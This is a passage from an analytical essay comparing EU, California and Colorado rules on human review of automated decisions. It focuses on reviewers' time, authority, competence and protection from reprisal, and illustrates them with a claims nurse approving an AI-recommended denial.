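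Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "Approve". The Article 29 Working Party tried to prevent this in guidance it revised in 2018, which says that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidance, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The nurse who approved the stroke patient's denial had both the authority and competence, but she considered only half a page out of 240.

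Courts have enforced the rule, including against Uber, which had relied on its reviewers in Kraków. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided whether to refuse the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer at the end of the process.

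Neither the article nor the guidance deals with how long a reviewer has or what happens to her if she refuses approval. Article 38 of the GDPR protects data protection officers, who monitor whether their companies comply with the law and may have to say unwelcome things. Companies may not dismiss or penalise them for doing that job, but the GDPR gives reviewers no equivalent protection.

### Awareness under the AI Act

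The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between suppliers and users of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, disregarding or reversing that output, and stopping the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. It includes health insurance only for risk assessment and pricing, so a private insurer's claims system might not be covered.

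These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual in a statute. Suppliers must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too heavily on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier object that making overseers aware of this doesn't change the system, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of over-reliance directly. A supplier could print a warning above the nurse's half-page summary and still leave out the patient's falls. Vicente and Matute's general warning had mixed results, which gives this objection some support.

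The Act does require more than awareness, because it also imposes a duty to design systems that people can oversee effectively. A regulator could read that duty as requiring a link from each statement in the summary to the page it came from. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements to draw on research about over-reliance, which might have much the same effect.

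The Act sets no minimum time for a review. Article 26 lets organisations decide how to use their own staff and resources to carry out the supplier's oversight measures, so an employer could argue that it is free to set a quota of 80 files. A nurse could reply that she is entitled to "necessary support", and that six minutes to review a 240-page file does not provide it.

The EU's whistleblowing law protects people who report breaches of the Act if their employer retaliates. But a reviewer who overrides a poor recommendation is usually doing her job rather than reporting a breach, and whistleblowing laws rarely protect people for doing their jobs.

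### Protection for people who overrule a platform

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive protects staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that work. The directive applies to companies that organise people's work through an app, such as Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 also requires these companies to have enough staff for this oversight and to give them the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

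A court could apply this protection fairly easily if a platform fired a reviewer the day after she reopened a driver's account. Applying it to performance targets is harder. If everyone on her team must finish 60 cases a day and an override takes three times as long as an approval, her figures get worse the more she overrides, although the platform can truthfully say that it treats everyone alike. The duty to have enough staff may protect her better than the ban on punishment.

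Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems' decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. This evaluation belongs to what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer of oversight, and it could reveal a pattern of wrong account closures that no single reviewer would see.

The directive has an obvious gap because it covers only reviewers who work for platforms. It leaves out claims nurses and warehouse supervisors, who may do the same kind of checking and have as much to lose.

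### From investigation to corroboration in California

Earlier versions of California's Senate Bill 947 would have required an "independent investigation" when an employer relied mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The version that became law in September 2026 requires only corroboration.

Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because his rate halved on Tuesday. His supervisor can corroborate the drop from the scanner log, but the system got its figure from that log. An investigator would ask what happened on Tuesday and might learn that a conveyor belt had broken down. A supervisor asked to corroborate the recommendation will look for evidence that the system is right, and she can find plenty of it without learning whether the system is wrong. An investigation takes longer, and a conscientious supervisor may well talk to the worker before corroborating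 anything.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking a law. It might therefore protect a supervisor who refuses to certify a corroboration that nobody carried out. A supervisor who looked into the case and disagreed with the system would have a weaker claim.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a system replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by showing human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that this involvement counts only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, weighs it together with other relevant information, and has the power to decide the case on that basis.

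The claims nurse would fail the part of the three-part test that requires reviewing other information. If the regulations applied to her insurer, it would have to notify patients and, in many cases, offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who could overturn the decision. To avoid these duties, a business would have to give its nurses time to read the files, or at least claim that it had. The test doesn't cover time or a reviewer's fear of her manager.

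### A score that someone has seen in Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems whose output "materially influences" a decision in fields such as hiring, housing, lending, healthcare and insurance, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's part in it and, on request, have a human reconsider it as far as commercially reasonable.

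An unsuccessful applicant has no way of knowing whether a score influenced the recruiter, and the recruiter may not know either. The rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore presume that a score, rank or recommendation influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. The employer must produce evidence to rebut this presumption.

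To rebut the presumption, the employer can show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output, and that she had the reasonably necessary time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point to a decision that went against the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews the candidates and looks at their work as well as their scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer could not rebut it if she had hired the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

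The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to an October draft under which the presumption applied if the decision-maker had seen the output and her decision agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on the Chamber's behalf that this confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy. The objection has some merit. With the invented figures used earlier, a system that is right 95% of the time and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time will agree in 770 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions even if she never sees its output.

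The Chamber asked the state to drop agreement as a trigger. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption applies if the employer has merely seen the output, which makes it broader. This rule is also better in one respect, because agreement alone is poor evidence of whether anyone checked. The employer decides how recruiters work and what records they keep, so it can prove what happened more easily than the applicant can.

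An employer could also avoid the presumption by having recruiters decide before they see any scores, then giving the scores to a separate team that looks for patterns in how they differ from the recruiters' decisions. This would not work if the system had already chosen which applications the recruiters saw.

The rebuttal's weakness is that an employer can collect most of this evidence without improving anyone's judgement. It can log that a file stayed open for 20 minutes and have the recruiter tick a box saying she read it. Holstein and colleagues' bonus for solving every picture had a similar result. Staney's list of evidence does not include how many wrong outputs a recruiter catches, though an employer with good results from seeded errors would presumably want to show them to the attorney general.

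### The person who reconsiders

Colorado's rules treat the person who reconsiders a decision differently from the person who made it. The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published in August 2026, went furthest in protecting the reviewer. Rule 7.7 of that draft prohibited upper management from steering the reviewer's decision and required the company to shield the reviewer from potential retaliation. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did.

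The Colorado draft treated freedom from steering and retaliation as part of having "meaningful authority" to approve, modify or override a decision. This is a sensible reading, since a reviewer who will lose shifts for overriding decisions has little real power to do so. It would also apply well beyond Colorado, because nearly every other law on human review requires the reviewer to have authority.

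It is unclear whether the rules adopted in November kept these protections, so a reviewer would need to check the final text before relying on them. Staney reports that the rules did keep the 10-day deadline for confirming a request, the 45-day deadline for completing the review, and a ban on AI assistance during the review. In October, the Chamber was still pressing for a narrower rule, arguing that the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override. However, the August draft also cited the statute as requiring that person to consider the relevant primary evidence.

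Even the August wording would not have protected the claims nurse, because she made the original decision and the protection covered only the person who reconsidered it. The draft would also have required companies to keep timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and her written reasons, but only when somebody had asked for a review. Those records would quickly expose decisions signed in 1.2 seconds. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal.

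A human review is meaningful if it could change the outcome. A full reversal shows that the reviewer had real power, but not that they considered the case, since someone could reverse every decision without reading anything. A reviewer who read carefully and found the decision correct would need other evidence to show that the review was meaningful.

Timing would have mattered more than definitions for the stroke patient, who went home on Friday and fell on Sunday, long before a 45-day deadline. The August draft said companies should suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". If that had applied to his insurer, and he had asked for a review before Friday, he might have stayed in rehabilitation while someone reviewed his case.

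The ban on AI assistance directly limits reliance on the system, because a company has to keep at least some people who can do the work without it, and those people cannot start from a fluent summary. But the ban also rules out an AI tool that searches a 240-page file for anything that contradicts the recommendation, which could be the fastest way to find the physiotherapist's note. A narrower rule might let the reviewer search the file with AI but forbid her to see another recommendation.

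The August draft made the availability of qualified reviewers one factor in deciding whether a review was commercially reasonable. A company that had let its staff lose their skills could therefore argue that it had no qualified reviewers left. The draft limited this argument by making the company prove its case, and by presuming that a review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing.

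### What businesses say it will cost

Businesses have objected to the cost and the timetable more than to the idea of human review. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months, or staged deadlines. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also feared conflicts with existing laws. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

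The complaint about missing estimates is fair, because the cost of reviews could vary widely. If a company rejects 10,000 applicants a year and a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviews would take about 67 hours a year if 2% of those applicants ask for one, and about 670 hours, or roughly a third of one employee's year, if 20% do. Few people may ask at first, but an online service that filed requests automatically could increase the number.

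California's privacy regulations exempt businesses below certain thresholds, including about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado has no exemption for size and also covers nonprofits, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Small firms have the strongest case that independent review isn't feasible. In a letting agency with five staff, where the owner decides who gets a flat, anyone else who reviews the decision is the owner's subordinate. The August draft allowed for this with the words "whenever feasible", and by considering a company's size when judging what was commercially reasonable. Both allowances are reasonable, but they protect the reviewer least in workplaces where she works most closely with the person she might contradict.

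The Act also does not apply to decisions about independent contractors, according to Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, so it would not help a driver whose account a platform had closed. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. Because the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue, a reviewer fired for overriding a system would have to sue under another law, even if the adopted rules do protect her.

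The state will also not penalise anyone when the Act takes effect on 1 January. The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law that the Act replaces. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules, under either the old law or a replacement, to ask for an injunction. If the adoption of rules on 19 November started that period, it ends on 17 December. The state cannot penalise or investigate companies for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The order came before the new Act existed, but its reference to a replacement suggests that the pause covers the Act, and Staney also treats the pause as covering it.

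### Which kind of dependence each rule addresses

The table compares what the rules require. It leaves out Senate Bill 947, which mainly sets a test for the evidence behind a dismissal.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Time | Evidence besides the output | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its guidance | To change the decision | Yes | Not mentioned | All relevant data | None |
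| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard or reverse the output | Yes, with training | Only "support" | Not specified | None for overriding |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | To override | Yes, with training | Enough staff | Not specified | Yes |
| California's privacy regulations | To make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Not mentioned | Any other relevant information | Not in the test |
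| Colorado, the person who first decides (adopted rules) | To conduct her own review | Subject expertise | As much as reasonably necessary | Substantial other information | None reported |
| Colorado, the person who reconsiders (August draft) | To approve, modify or override | Yes, with training | No minimum | Primary evidence, without AI help | Yes, and freedom from steering |

Only the Platform Work Directive and Colorado's August draft directly address a reviewer's dependence on her employer. The other rules give her the authority to refuse but don't cover what happens to her if she uses it. An insurer could comply with those rules by formally allowing nurses to override the AI system, even if it showed them their override rates at every appraisal.

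Lawmakers have done more to address the reviewer's reliance on the system. The GDPR guidance, California's privacy regulations and both parts of Colorado's rules call for the reviewer to look at something other than the output and to know enough to judge it. The AI Act's requirements for competence and training also help, but its provision on automation bias only makes the reviewer aware of a weakness she may not be able to correct. Senate Bill 947 requires some supporting information, but the supervisor can take it from the same log the system used.

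Laws that require only that a person sign off, like many of the state insurance bills that Schwarcz described, address neither kind of dependence. They can make things worse if the signature helps the company deny that a machine made the decision.

Colorado's phrase about necessary time may matter most for the claims nurse, because her quota creates both kinds of dependence. If an insurer had to prove that she had enough time, it would need to explain how she could read 240 pages in six minutes. The simplest way to avoid that question would be to lower her quota, which would also make it easier for her to refuse.
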